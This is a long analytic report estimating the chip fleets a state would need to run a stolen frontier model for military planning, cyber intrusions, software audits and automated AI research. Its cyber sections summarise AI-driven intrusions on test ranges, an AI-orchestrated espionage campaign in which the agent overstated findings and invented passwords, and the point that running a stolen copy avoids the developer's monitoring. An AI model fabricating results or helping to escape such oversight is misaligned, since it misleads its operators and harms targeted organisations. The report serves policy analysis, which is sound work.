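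Theoretical estimates fall near the top of that range or above it. Erdil's 530 per H100 is for a smaller model and leaves out the work of reading prompts. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 could write 400,000 tokens per second, or about 2,400 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's purely theoretical model overestimated InferenceX results five-fold on average, though by less at high throughput. Epoch AI therefore fitted the model to those results by assuming that chips reach only 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth. The 400,000 figure includes this correction but is still an extrapolation, because the highest-throughput tests of Kimi models used systems much smaller than a full rack. Measurements are the better guide to what a state could manage in its first year with a stolen model.

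### How much the software matters

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro, AMD's MI355X chip could give each user only one or two tokens per second, and it could use only an 8-bit version of the weights. Between 25 April and 27 May, AMD's engineers raised the chip's throughput on the model more than 100-fold. According to Shan and colleagues, almost all of the gain came from replacing general-purpose code with routines written for the chip. Running the model's experts at 4 bits was another large step. SemiAnalysis has since measured the MI355X on AgentX at 36,512 total tokens per second, just over half the figure for a GB300 at the same speed per user.

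A hundredfold gain is possible only when performance is very poor to begin with. Over about the same period, the B200, which worked properly from the first day, improved by a factor of 1.7. Throughput on a B300 set-up using different software tripled in less than a week. Once the software works, further gains seem to be only a few-fold.

Bad software can also fail without anyone noticing. One routine in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's program for serving models, was written for models with an internal width of 4,096 numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's width is 7,168, so a built-in check stopped the program with an error. Nvidia's engineers removed the check. For over a week afterward, the program ran without crashing on its default settings but produced invalid text, until Shan and colleagues traced the fault and submitted a fix.

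A thief could easily run into this kind of trouble with a closed model whose design no public software supports. Engineers at several companies also spent thousands of hours working openly on support for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a state could not ask them for help with a stolen model. But it could steal the developer's serving code along with the weights, or have AI agents work on the problem. SemiAnalysis reports that coding agents already speed up this kind of tuning when they can follow a known template, though new designs still need expert judgement. A capable state would probably lose months at most, so a treaty could not rely on poor software to keep throughput low.

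### Huawei's chips

China is the state most likely to run a stolen model on chips that Nvidia did not make, and there is little public evidence about those chips. Huawei's Ascend software supported DeepSeek-V4 on the day the model was released, while AMD's software had no useful support for it that day. Shan and colleagues report that DeepSeek has served part of its public traffic on Ascend chips since then. They also examined a recording of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash running across 16 processors on the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newest chip meant for decode and training, and found that calculation and communication overlapped well.

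None of this gives a throughput that analysts can compare with Nvidia's. Huawei's published benchmarks give the time per decode step. Speculative decoding can produce several tokens in one step, so calculating throughput also requires the number of drafted tokens that the model accepts, which varies with the workload. In June, Shan and colleagues had their own measurements but were saving them for a later article comparing Ascend with the H200 and B200. *About InferenceX* lists no Huawei chips.

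For now, the least bad assumption is that an Ascend chip generates as many tokens per H100-equivalent as an Nvidia chip, though the true figure could be further below this than above it. The Ascend software clearly works, but only a few companies know how much of the hardware's capacity it uses.

### From throughput to fleet size

The number of chips that a given amount of work requires is

chips needed = (agents × tokens per second per agent) ÷ (tokens per second per chip × utilisation)

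Both token figures must count the same thing, which here is written tokens. Tokens per second per agent is the average over the whole working day, including time spent waiting for tools. Utilisation is the share of the fleet's measured throughput that the state uses. It is below 100% because demand varies, hardware breaks down and engineers take machines offline. The estimates here assume 50%, which is a guess. A fleet with a constant queue of work could do better.

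An agent's average rate can be much lower than its speed while writing. The eight B300s ran 384 agents, or 48 per chip. If each chip wrote between 224 and 336 tokens per second, as in the later AgentX results, each agent averaged 5 to 7 tokens per second. Some of the pauses in the recorded sessions may have been people thinking, and an autonomous agent wouldn't have those pauses, so 10 tokens per second is a reasonable estimate for an agent that uses tools a lot. An agent that reasons almost without stopping might average 50.

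If each H100-equivalent generates 100 tokens per second, 1,000 agents averaging 10 tokens per second each need 10,000 ÷ (100 × 0.5) = 200 H100-equivalents. If the agents reason continuously at 50 tokens per second, they need 1,000 H100-equivalents, or one each.

### A larger model

A closed frontier model is probably larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The middle case, 5 trillion parameters, is about three times as large. If the active parameters grow in proportion, each token takes three times as much arithmetic and each pass reads three times as many weights. Throughput per chip should then fall to about a third, or 33 written tokens per second per H100-equivalent.

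Erdil's model gives a similar penalty. For GPT-4, at its reported size and 16 bits per parameter, it implies an output of about 130 tokens per second per H100, a quarter of the figure for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4 has nearly three times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, and each takes twice as much memory.

The penalty can be far worse if the state spreads the model over too few chips. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the closest public stand-in for a closed frontier model, and Quilici and colleagues put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. It fits on eight B300s, but its weights leave room for only 3.25 million tokens of cache. In SemiAnalysis' early tests on recorded coding sessions, throughput stopped rising at about eight simultaneous agents. Beyond that, the agents' histories kept displacing one another from memory, and the share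 of input found in the cache fell below 10%, although 95% was possible. The same server with DeepSeek-V4-Pro handled 384 agents. A state would avoid most of this loss by giving each instance more chips, which has little downside for a large fleet but may be impossible for a small one.

The table applies the formula to both models at 50% utilisation. It uses measured throughput for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the assumed factor of three for the larger model.

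| Fleet in H100-equivalents | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents averaging 10 tokens per second | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents averaging 50 | 5-trillion-parameter model, agents averaging 10 | 5-trillion-parameter model, agents averaging 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10 | too small with H100s or B300s | too small with H100s or B300s |
| 100 | 500 | 100 | 170 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,700 | 330 |
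| 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 17,000 | 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 170,000 | 33,000 |

Every number in the table could be about three times too high for a state with older chips, or five times too low for one with well-tuned racks of the newest chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits into the smallest fleet, 10 H100-equivalents, only if the chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Eight H200s have enough memory and, on paper, so do four B300s. At the rate Nvidia reports for the H200, eight would support 11 coding agents at 30 tokens per second, so the top row's figure of 50 agents is optimistic for that set-up.

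## How large a fleet would military planning need?

Armed forces use language models for jobs as small as drafting a staff paper and as large as reading every message an intelligence agency intercepts. A headquarters staff needs few tokens, because people have to read what the model writes. War-gaming, in which the model plays out a conflict many times, needs more, because nobody reads most of the moves. Analysis of intercepted text and imagery can need far more than either, because the volume depends on how much the state collects, not on how many analysts it employs.

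The estimates below come from the fleet formula, not from any published estimate of a military fleet. They use the assumed 5-trillion-parameter model at 50% utilisation, so each H100-equivalent writes about 16.5 tokens per second, or 1.4 million a day. For work that is mostly reading, they use a third of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's measured rate, or about 300 tokens per second, which at 50% utilisation is about 13 million tokens a day per H100-equivalent.

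### What the US armed forces run

The Pentagon's general-purpose AI service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The department had about 80,000 AI users that month (DefenseScoop, 2026). By May 2026, 1.3 million people had sent GenAI.mil more than 57 million prompts (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*, 2026). In September, the service had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). The department's whole workforce, military and civilian, is 3 million (Fortune, 2026).

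Even with this many users, the load is small. Through May, each user had sent an average of about 44 prompts in more than five months, or roughly 350,000 prompts a day for the whole service. Assuming the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, about 250 H100-equivalents could have generated them. Agents could need far more computing power. The Department of War, as the US government now calls the Defense Department, says that staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil in its first six months, but it doesn't say how much they run. If 100,000 agents each generated 10 tokens per second around the clock, they would need about 60,000 H100-equivalents.

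The best public figure for military load comes from the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a court filing that Maven users process nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the department's top-secret network (Terrill, 2026, *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*). Stanley also wrote that US forces used xAI's Grok model to help deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of combat in Iran, but he did not explain how Grok helped.

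The reported figure does not separate tokens read from tokens written. Handling the load with the 5-trillion-parameter model would take 150 H100-equivalents if Maven's models read nearly all of the tokens, and 1,400 if they wrote them all. The number needed is probably much nearer 150, since Stanley compared the total to 6 million pages of text "being processed". So a system that the US military used in a major war may need only a few hundred H100-equivalents on its most secret network, plus more for other networks.

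The US is budgeting for far more hardware. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and data centres for the spy agencies, which Congress must still approve, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. If we assume a cost of $100,000 per chip, including a secure building, that would buy 90,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The Pentagon separately wants $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for supercomputers and secure data centres, according to FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal*. Some of this capacity would go to training models on classified data, which a state with a stolen model could skip. Still, a rich state evidently expects to use much more computing power than Maven's current load would need.

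### What is known about China

Evidence about the Chinese military comes mostly from its purchasing notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, intelligence and targeting. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) gives examples from as late as 2025. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison. A military laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures with the help of two language models, one with 70 billion parameters and the other with 32 billion.

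Sixteen H100s are just enough to hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but that is one laboratory's request and does not indicate the military's total. McFaul and Bresnick write that the notices do not let them assess the scale of the military's use of American chips. A notice also shows what a unit wanted, but not whether the unit received it or found it useful. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, describes a continuing debate in which some powerful Chinese institutions back DeepSeek for military use and others remain sceptical.

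### Do the models plan well?

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the step in US military planning where a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with 10 to 12 documents, and 1,257 pass/fail requirements for a good brief. The models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, which another model graded. Four trained planners also graded a sample of 190 items. The grading model's judgments matched the planners' majority view, where there was one, 78% of the time, and matched individual planners' judgments about as often as the planners agreed with one another.

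The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the sixteen main models, briefs met 58% of the requirements stated outright in a document, but only 33% of those a planner would have to infer. Most failures were omissions. Every brief also contained several of the mistakes that the experts had listed in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact.

None of this shows whether a model improves a staff's planning. The planners wrote no briefs for comparison, and the test did not compare staffs working with and without a model. Earlier work does not answer the question either. Researchers judged COA-GPT, a 2024 system for drafting courses of action, by the outcomes of simulated battles, and most other research has examined how models behave in crises, such as whether they escalate.

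Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, got 56% of items right, while OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra got 53%. The difference is within the margin of error, so a state that stole GPT-6 Astra for this kind of work might gain nothing over downloading GLM-5.3 for free. GPT-6 Astra's score also barely moved when it used more computing power, going from 24 reasoning tokens per brief at low effort to 3,533 at high effort. However, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had each model write its brief from a single prompt, and a team of agents that checked one another's drafts might do better.

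### A headquarters staff

The test also provides data for estimating the number of tokens per task. The documents for each crisis ran from 36,000 to 243,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 to 61,000 tokens. A 3,000-word brief is about 4,000 tokens, and the highest average any provider reported for reasoning was just under 10,000. Together these come to about 14,000, so 15,000 written tokens per task is a generous estimate. The throughput figure already accounts for reading the documents, because it comes from tests with eight tokens read for each one written.

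Suppose that 1,000 planners each give the model 10 such tasks in a 12-hour day. The model has to write 150 million tokens in 43,200 seconds, or about 3,500 per second:

3,500 ÷ (33 × 0.5) ≈ 210 H100-equivalents

Ten tasks a day is a lot for one planner. A human-written brief takes a planning team a week or more, according to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, and someone would have to read the 10,000 drafts this staff produced every day. The average Maven user also uses only 20,000 to 40,000 tokens a day on the top-secret network, while each planner here would use nearly half a million, most of them read by the model rather than written by it.

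The size of the fleet depends most on how many agents work for each planner. If every planner kept five agents running at 10 tokens per second to check plans for weaknesses and revise them, the staff would need about 3,000 H100-equivalents. A small staff that only wants drafts could manage with a single copy of the model, which takes at least 48 H100s.

### War-gaming

A war game run entirely by language models might have 10 players, including commanders on both sides and an umpire, who each write 2,000 tokens in each of 50 turns. That comes to a million written tokens per game. These inputs are assumptions. Playing 1,000 games in 24 hours would take about 700 H100-equivalents, and playing 10,000 in the same time would take about 7,000.

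According to The Decoder, researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek-based system can analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take human planners 48 hours. Doing this at a million tokens per scenario would take about 2 million H100-equivalents, even with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's higher throughput. The system almost certainly uses much less computing power, perhaps because a conventional simulation works out the fighting while the language model writes orders or summarises results.

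That division of labour makes the length of each game the most important assumption. If the model writes only the two sides' plans and a short assessment, 20,000 tokens per game may be enough, and one copy of the model could run 1,000 games a day. A state would also gain less from thousands of extra games than it might expect. Models and human experts behave differently in war games, so repetition gives a more precise picture of how the model would fight, but the enemy may fight differently.

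### Intercepts and imagery

This estimate uses no public figures for daily intercepts or images, so its inputs are the weakest of the three estimates. If a state collects 10 million messages and call transcripts a day, averaging 500 tokens each, it has 5 billion tokens to process, which about 400 H100-equivalents could read. If it also photographs a million square kilometres a day at 30-centimetre resolution, and the model needs 1,000 tokens per million pixels, the images add 11 billion tokens and about 850 H100-equivalents, for a total of roughly 1,200.

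A much larger volume, such as a billion messages a day, would need 39,000 H100-equivalents. Video from 1,000 drones, at one million-pixel frame per second, would need another 6,700. With the satellite images, the fleet would come to about 46,000.

The size of the fleet depends most on how much of this material reaches the stolen model. A state could use a small model to screen everything and pass on only 1%, which would cut the fleet from 46,000 to under 500, plus whatever the small model needs. Most agencies would probably do this. But the Philadelphia Inquirer reports that AI is particularly valuable to US agencies for finding intercepts they had overlooked, and a crude filter might miss the same ones. A state that wanted the stolen model to analyse everything it collected would need the larger fleet.

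The table gives each estimate and a range based on the alternatives above. The throughput figures add further uncertainty, because older chips could triple the size of the fleets and well-tuned racks of the newest chips could cut the larger fleets to a fifth of the estimated size.

| Work | Assumed load | Fleet in H100-equivalents | Range | Range on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters staff | 1,000 planners, 10 tasks each in 12 hours, 15,000 written tokens per task | 210 | 50–3,000 | 100–1,000 |
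| War-gaming | 1,000 games in 24 hours, 1 million written tokens per game | 700 | 50–7,000 | 100–10,000 |
| Intercepts and imagery | 16 billion tokens read in 24 hours | 1,200 | 50–46,000 | 100–100,000 |

### Wartime peaks and separate networks

A state may need more chips than its average use implies, because it has to be ready for war and can run secret work only on certain machines. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the Iran operation began. Some of that increase was ordinary growth, as the Pentagon was also extending the system to all its commands and the National Guard. If war doubled both the number of planners and the number of tasks each one assigned, the staff in the table would need 840 H100-equivalents instead of 210. Most of those chips would sit idle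 in peacetime, with a five-day week.

Secrecy raises the minimum number of chips a state needs, however little it uses the model. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges because it has to be secure, and wants some of it in containers close to the fighting. US classified data centres are physically separate from ordinary ones, which companies cannot quickly convert to classified use. Each separate network needs at least one full copy of the model. A state with three networks, each with a main site and a backup, would need six copies, or about 290 to 1,000 H100s.

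These effects can make a small fleet several times larger, but they matter much less for a large one. A fleet of 46,000 chips can easily hold six copies of the model, and much of its work can wait. In a crisis, the state could pause war games and the analysis of old images to free chips for urgent planning, provided those chips were on the right network. Agencies can also work around shortages. The White House let the National Security Agency keep using Anthropic's Mythos partly to work around a lack of new chips, since Mythos can run on the previous generation.

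A state could also choose to relax the rule that secret work needs its own machines. Former US intelligence officials told the New York Times that agencies could do some work on unclassified networks, at the risk of exposing secrets. A state at war might accept that risk and take over civilian data centres that it had openly declared under a treaty. If it planned to do this, it could keep a much smaller secret fleet in peacetime, sized for everyday work.

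## How large a fleet would cyber operations need?

A stolen model could be used on a large scale to search software for unknown flaws and to break into networks. Testers have published token or dollar budgets for both tasks, so the inputs are firmer than those for military planning. The estimates again assume a 5-trillion-parameter model at 50% utilisation, so each H100-equivalent generates 16.5 tokens per second.

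### What one simulated intrusion takes

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack, which has 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second range that no model had solved before.

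Most of those 100 million tokens are earlier text sent to the model again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Opus, so $85 would have bought at most 3.4 million of them, even if input had been free. The true number is probably much lower. In the AgentX recordings of coding agents, one token in every 214 to 321 was output, which would mean 300,000 to 470,000 output tokens per run.

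One copy of the stolen model on 48 H100s could attack a network like this about 170 times a day if each attempt took 400,000 written tokens, or 20 times a day if each took 3.4 million. Longer intrusions would need more tokens, because the number a model uses grows with the time a human expert would take, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

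Real networks are also harder to attack than AISI's ranges, where the model always starts inside the network, faces no active defenders, and isn't penalized for setting off alarms.

### How success rises with the budget

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per task. About 8% of the tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and none reached $60. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

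A state that uses ten times as many tokens on one target therefore gets the benefit of just over three doublings. If it spreads them across ten similar targets instead, it can expect ten times as many successes. AISI and the security company Irregular found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows and then rises, because some long runs have gone wrong beyond repair. A state might still use long runs if it badly wanted a particular target.

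The same logarithm makes it hard for a weaker model to catch up by using more tokens. In one Anthropic test, which left out some of the browser's protections, models tried to turn known crashes in Firefox into exploits, programs that use a flaw to take control. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 trials and Opus 4.6 in two, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests. A state could therefore gain more from stealing a model for cyber operations than for mission analysis, where a free model did about as well.

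### The price of a software audit

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the cost of several searches for software flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video program, cost about $10,000.

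Smaller programs cost less to audit. The Italian company ISGroup used AI models to audit GlobaLeaks, a platform for whistleblowers that had already been through six professional audits. The models cost $3,140, according to *What an LLM Can Find* (Paganini, 2026). They processed 1.24 billion tokens over 12,000 requests, according to *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?* (ISGroup, 2026), and the auditors confirmed 29 vulnerabilities and 12 ways to knock the service offline. The work took a month, and the developers have fixed all the confirmed vulnerabilities, according to GlobaLeaks (2026). In another test, AISI had models look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens.

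The largest organised test was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, held in August 2025 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven teams' automated systems searched 53 software projects for about 143 hours. Each team had $50,000 to spend on models and $85,000 for cloud computing. The 24 code collections behind the scored projects contain about 9.6 million lines, so a team could spend at most about half a cent per line on models. Without a budget limit, a single system can spend more than $1,000 an hour, according to *OSS-CRS* (2026). Much of the other computing, such as feeding a program random inputs until it crashes, runs on ordinary processors, which a treaty that counts accelerators would not cover.

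A quick scan can be far cheaper. Contrast Security, which sells security software, paid $315 to scan 2 million lines of code, according to *Triaging AI Scanner Output Costs 400x More Than Running the Scan* (Smith, 2026). That is about 30 times cheaper per line than the DARPA limit. But the scan produced 3,560 findings, and the company estimated that checking them would take $128,000 of an engineer's time.

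### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the best-documented real operation in September 2025. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

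Anthropic published no token count, but it said request rates peaked at multiple operations per second. If that means five requests per second, each with the roughly 430 written tokens typical of the AgentX recordings, the campaign's peak was about 2,150 written tokens per second. Running the 5-trillion-parameter model at that rate would take 130 H100-equivalents. It would take about 50 at two requests per second and 260 at ten. All three figures are closest to the 100 mark on the common scale.

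The group was using Anthropic's own service, so Anthropic could see what it was doing and banned its accounts over the next ten days. A state running a stolen copy would avoid both the monitoring and the bans.

### Phishing, fake posts and cloned voices

Some digital harms need so little computing that stealing a frontier model for them would be pointless. In *Small models, big threats*, a RAND study from January, Puri (2026) simulated four campaigns modelled on past cases: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, a network of fake accounts posting about Brexit, phone scams with cloned voices, and fake nude images for blackmail. Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, audio and images and measured what it took to generate them on an Nvidia V100, a chip from 2017. Repeated simulations varied each campaign's size and settings. The email campaign, for example, ranged from 2,500 to 25,000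 messages of 100 to 500 tokens, sent over 15 to 30 days.

Puri then raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work such as researching the victims. Ten V100s still had more computing power than any of these estimates required. They equal about 1.3 H100s, well below the bottom of the common scale, and Puri says they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. The ordinary business and research workloads that Puri measured all needed more computing than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also catch much harmless work.

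The study assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, which Puri concedes is not fully proven. A larger model would change the conclusion less than one might expect, because even the biggest email campaign comes to only 12.5 million tokens. The stolen model could write that in 15 days with little more than half an H100-equivalent of throughput, though it would still need 48 H100s to hold its weights. None of the simulated campaigns involves finding software flaws or moving through a defended network, so the study has little bearing on the fleet needed for those tasks.

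### Auditing a nation's software in a month

The first worked example assumes a national-scale body of software of 2,000 programs, though a large country uses many more. Half could be open-source projects. Anthropic says it has scanned more than 1,000 of these, which in its view support much of the internet (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The other half could be commercial products, such as office software and the programs that run factories.

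OpenBSD provides the cost per program. Its thousand runs cost up to $20 each. If tokens cost the same as in AISI's Opus runs, $20 bought about 24 million, of which the model wrote roughly 100,000. (If Mythos Preview cost more per token, it wrote fewer.) That makes 100 million written tokens per audit, or 200 billion for all 2,000 programs. Over 30 days, the fleet has to write about 77,000 tokens per second:

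77,000 ÷ (33 × 0.5) ≈ 4,700 H100-equivalents

The GlobaLeaks audit would take one H100-equivalent about 95 days if the stolen model had to read all 1.24 billion tokens afresh, which is similar to the 70 days for the OpenBSD audit. The fleet estimate could be much too high or too low. Quick scans at a tenth of the effort would need 470 H100-equivalents, while thorough audits of 10,000 programs would need 23,000.

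The size of the fleet depends as much on the deadline as on the amount of software. A state that spread the 2,000 audits over a year would need fewer than 400 H100-equivalents, but many of the programs would have changed by the end of the year.

### Keeping 1,000 agents running

A fleet of 1,000 agents needs about 600 H100-equivalents if each agent writes 10 tokens per second. If the agents reason almost without stopping, at 50 tokens per second each, the fleet needs about 3,000. Agents trying to stay hidden may spend most of their time waiting, and 1,000 of them averaging 2 tokens per second each would need only about 120.

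| Work | Assumed load | Fleet in H100-equivalents | Range | Range on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign like that of 2025, at its peak | 5 requests per second, 430 written tokens each | 130 | 50–260 | 100 |
| 1,000 agents running continuously | 10 written tokens per second each | 600 | 120–3,000 | 100–1,000 |
| Audit of a nation's software | 2,000 programs in 30 days, 100 million written tokens each | 4,700 | 470–23,000 | 1,000–10,000 |

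The same uncertainty about throughput applies here as for the military fleets.

### Is cyber the easiest use to fit into a small fleet?

A fleet of 48 H100s would probably be enough for a state that wants a few useful software flaws. Running one copy of the model, it could audit about 20 programs a month as thoroughly as Anthropic audited OpenBSD. These could include the main operating systems, browsers and makes of network equipment, and a flaw in any of them might work against every organisation that uses it. The audits can also run slowly in large batches, which gets the most work out of each chip.

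One copy of the model can also handle drafting for a headquarters staff, but the benefit of that work is in doubt, whereas an exploit either opens a system or doesn't. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic turned a known Linux flaw into full control of a machine in less than a day for under $2,000.

The claim fails for a state that wants to audit all of a nation's software. Doing that in a month takes more chips than the central estimate for a headquarters staff, for 1,000 war games a day, or for a day's intercepts and images.

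### Operators and access

A state may run short of operators before it runs short of chips. In the examples Anthropic gives from the 2025 campaign, one to four hours of Claude's work needed 2 to 10 minutes of an operator's time, and two to six hours of sorting stolen data needed 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, one operator can supervise roughly 18 to 30 agents. A thousand agents would need 33 to 56 operators on duty at a time, or about 170 to 280 people in five shifts. A large intelligence service could probably staff that, but a small one might struggle.

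The operators also have to check the model's work. In the 2025 campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, including passwords that didn't work. A full audit would produce more findings to check. If each of the 2,000 programs yielded 40 findings and each took half an hour to check, as Contrast Security assumes, more than 200 people would need a month to check them all. Defenders face the same problem. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 reports for six projects.

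Checking limits an attacker less than a defender who has to fix everything. The attacker can skip much of it because a few working flaws are enough, and for some kinds of flaw a program can confirm automatically that a crash is real. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

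Access to worthwhile targets looks like a tighter limit. A thousand agents could make about 2,000 attempts a day on networks like AISI's, but each would need a way in first, and the 2025 group chose only about 30 targets. The hardest targets may also be too difficult for the agents. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but none in the most difficult group, and had no success against fully hardened systems.

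### Defenders with the same model and more chips

The developer of a stolen model still has its own copy and can use it to defend the software a thief would attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an experiment from April 2026, gives some idea of how much this might help. The attacking agent took over every machine when it had no opposition, but its success fell to between 0% and 55% when a second agent defended the network.

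Defenders can also search for flaws on a much larger scale. The $9 billion that US spy agencies have requested could buy about 40 times as many chips as the national audit would need. In the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, far faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. More chips help less with patching than with finding flaws, although companies fixing their own code moved faster, patching over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7.

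Defenders also might not find the same flaws as the attacker. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell 2026) reports that the security company Echo had three models search the same three open-source projects. Of the 121 distinct issues they found, only one turned up in all three searches, and 100 (83%) turned up in just one. A defender relying on a different model could therefore miss most of what a thief finds. A defender using the stolen model itself should find more of the same flaws, but ISGroup lists run-to-run variation in results as one of the method's limitations.

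Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run but think attackers could have the advantage at first. Josh Aas, in Internet Security Research Group's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), says nobody knows which side will benefit more. Slow patching makes an early advantage for attackers plausible, and that advantage would favour a state that used its copy soon after the theft. To maintain a stock of flaws, a state would have to keep its fleet searching, because each patch makes one of them less useful.

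## How large a fleet would automated AI research need?

A stolen model starts to fall behind as soon as it is stolen, because its developer keeps working on the next one. To keep up, the state has to do its own AI research, and it would probably use the stolen model for this.

Automated research uses chips in two ways. Some run the AI researchers, which write code, read results and decide what to try. Others run the experiments, which usually test an idea by training a small model or retraining a large one for a while. The fleet formula covers only the researchers, so the experiments need a separate estimate, and they may well take more chips than the researchers do. The estimates for the researchers use the same 5-trillion-parameter model and 50% utilisation as before.

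### A problem that needed no experiments

Mathematics shows what the automated researchers might need apart from training runs, because a proof requires none. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They may have had a head start, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

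Suppose each agent wrote 50 tokens per second, the rate assumed earlier for agents that reason almost without stopping. Together they would have written 500,000 tokens per second:

500,000 ÷ (33 × 0.5) ≈ 30,000 H100-equivalents

At the June rate that Shan and colleagues measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 10,000 agents would need about 9 megawatts of B200 chips at full use, or 18 at 50% utilisation. The rate was nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, but the model wrote only a ninth of those tokens. Counting all of them as output would make one megawatt seem enough. The 30,000 H100-equivalents for the larger model would draw about 29 megawatts. This is less than three times the 18-megawatt figure because the estimate for the larger model assumes faster serving than the June test achieved.

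Over 88 hours the agents would have written 158 billion tokens, somewhat less than the 200 billion assumed for auditing a nation's software. The fleet is six times larger than the one for the audit because the work took less than four days instead of 30. A state that could wait a month for its proof might manage with 3,700 H100-equivalents, provided that fewer agents working for longer could also produce it. The fleet's size depends just as much on how fast each agent writes. At 10 tokens per second per agent, the 88-hour schedule would take 6,000 H100-equivalents.

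### What agents do in AI companies now

AI research is less tidy than a proof, and agents still do only part of it. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The figures are from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), a summary of the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better models might not explain all of the rise.

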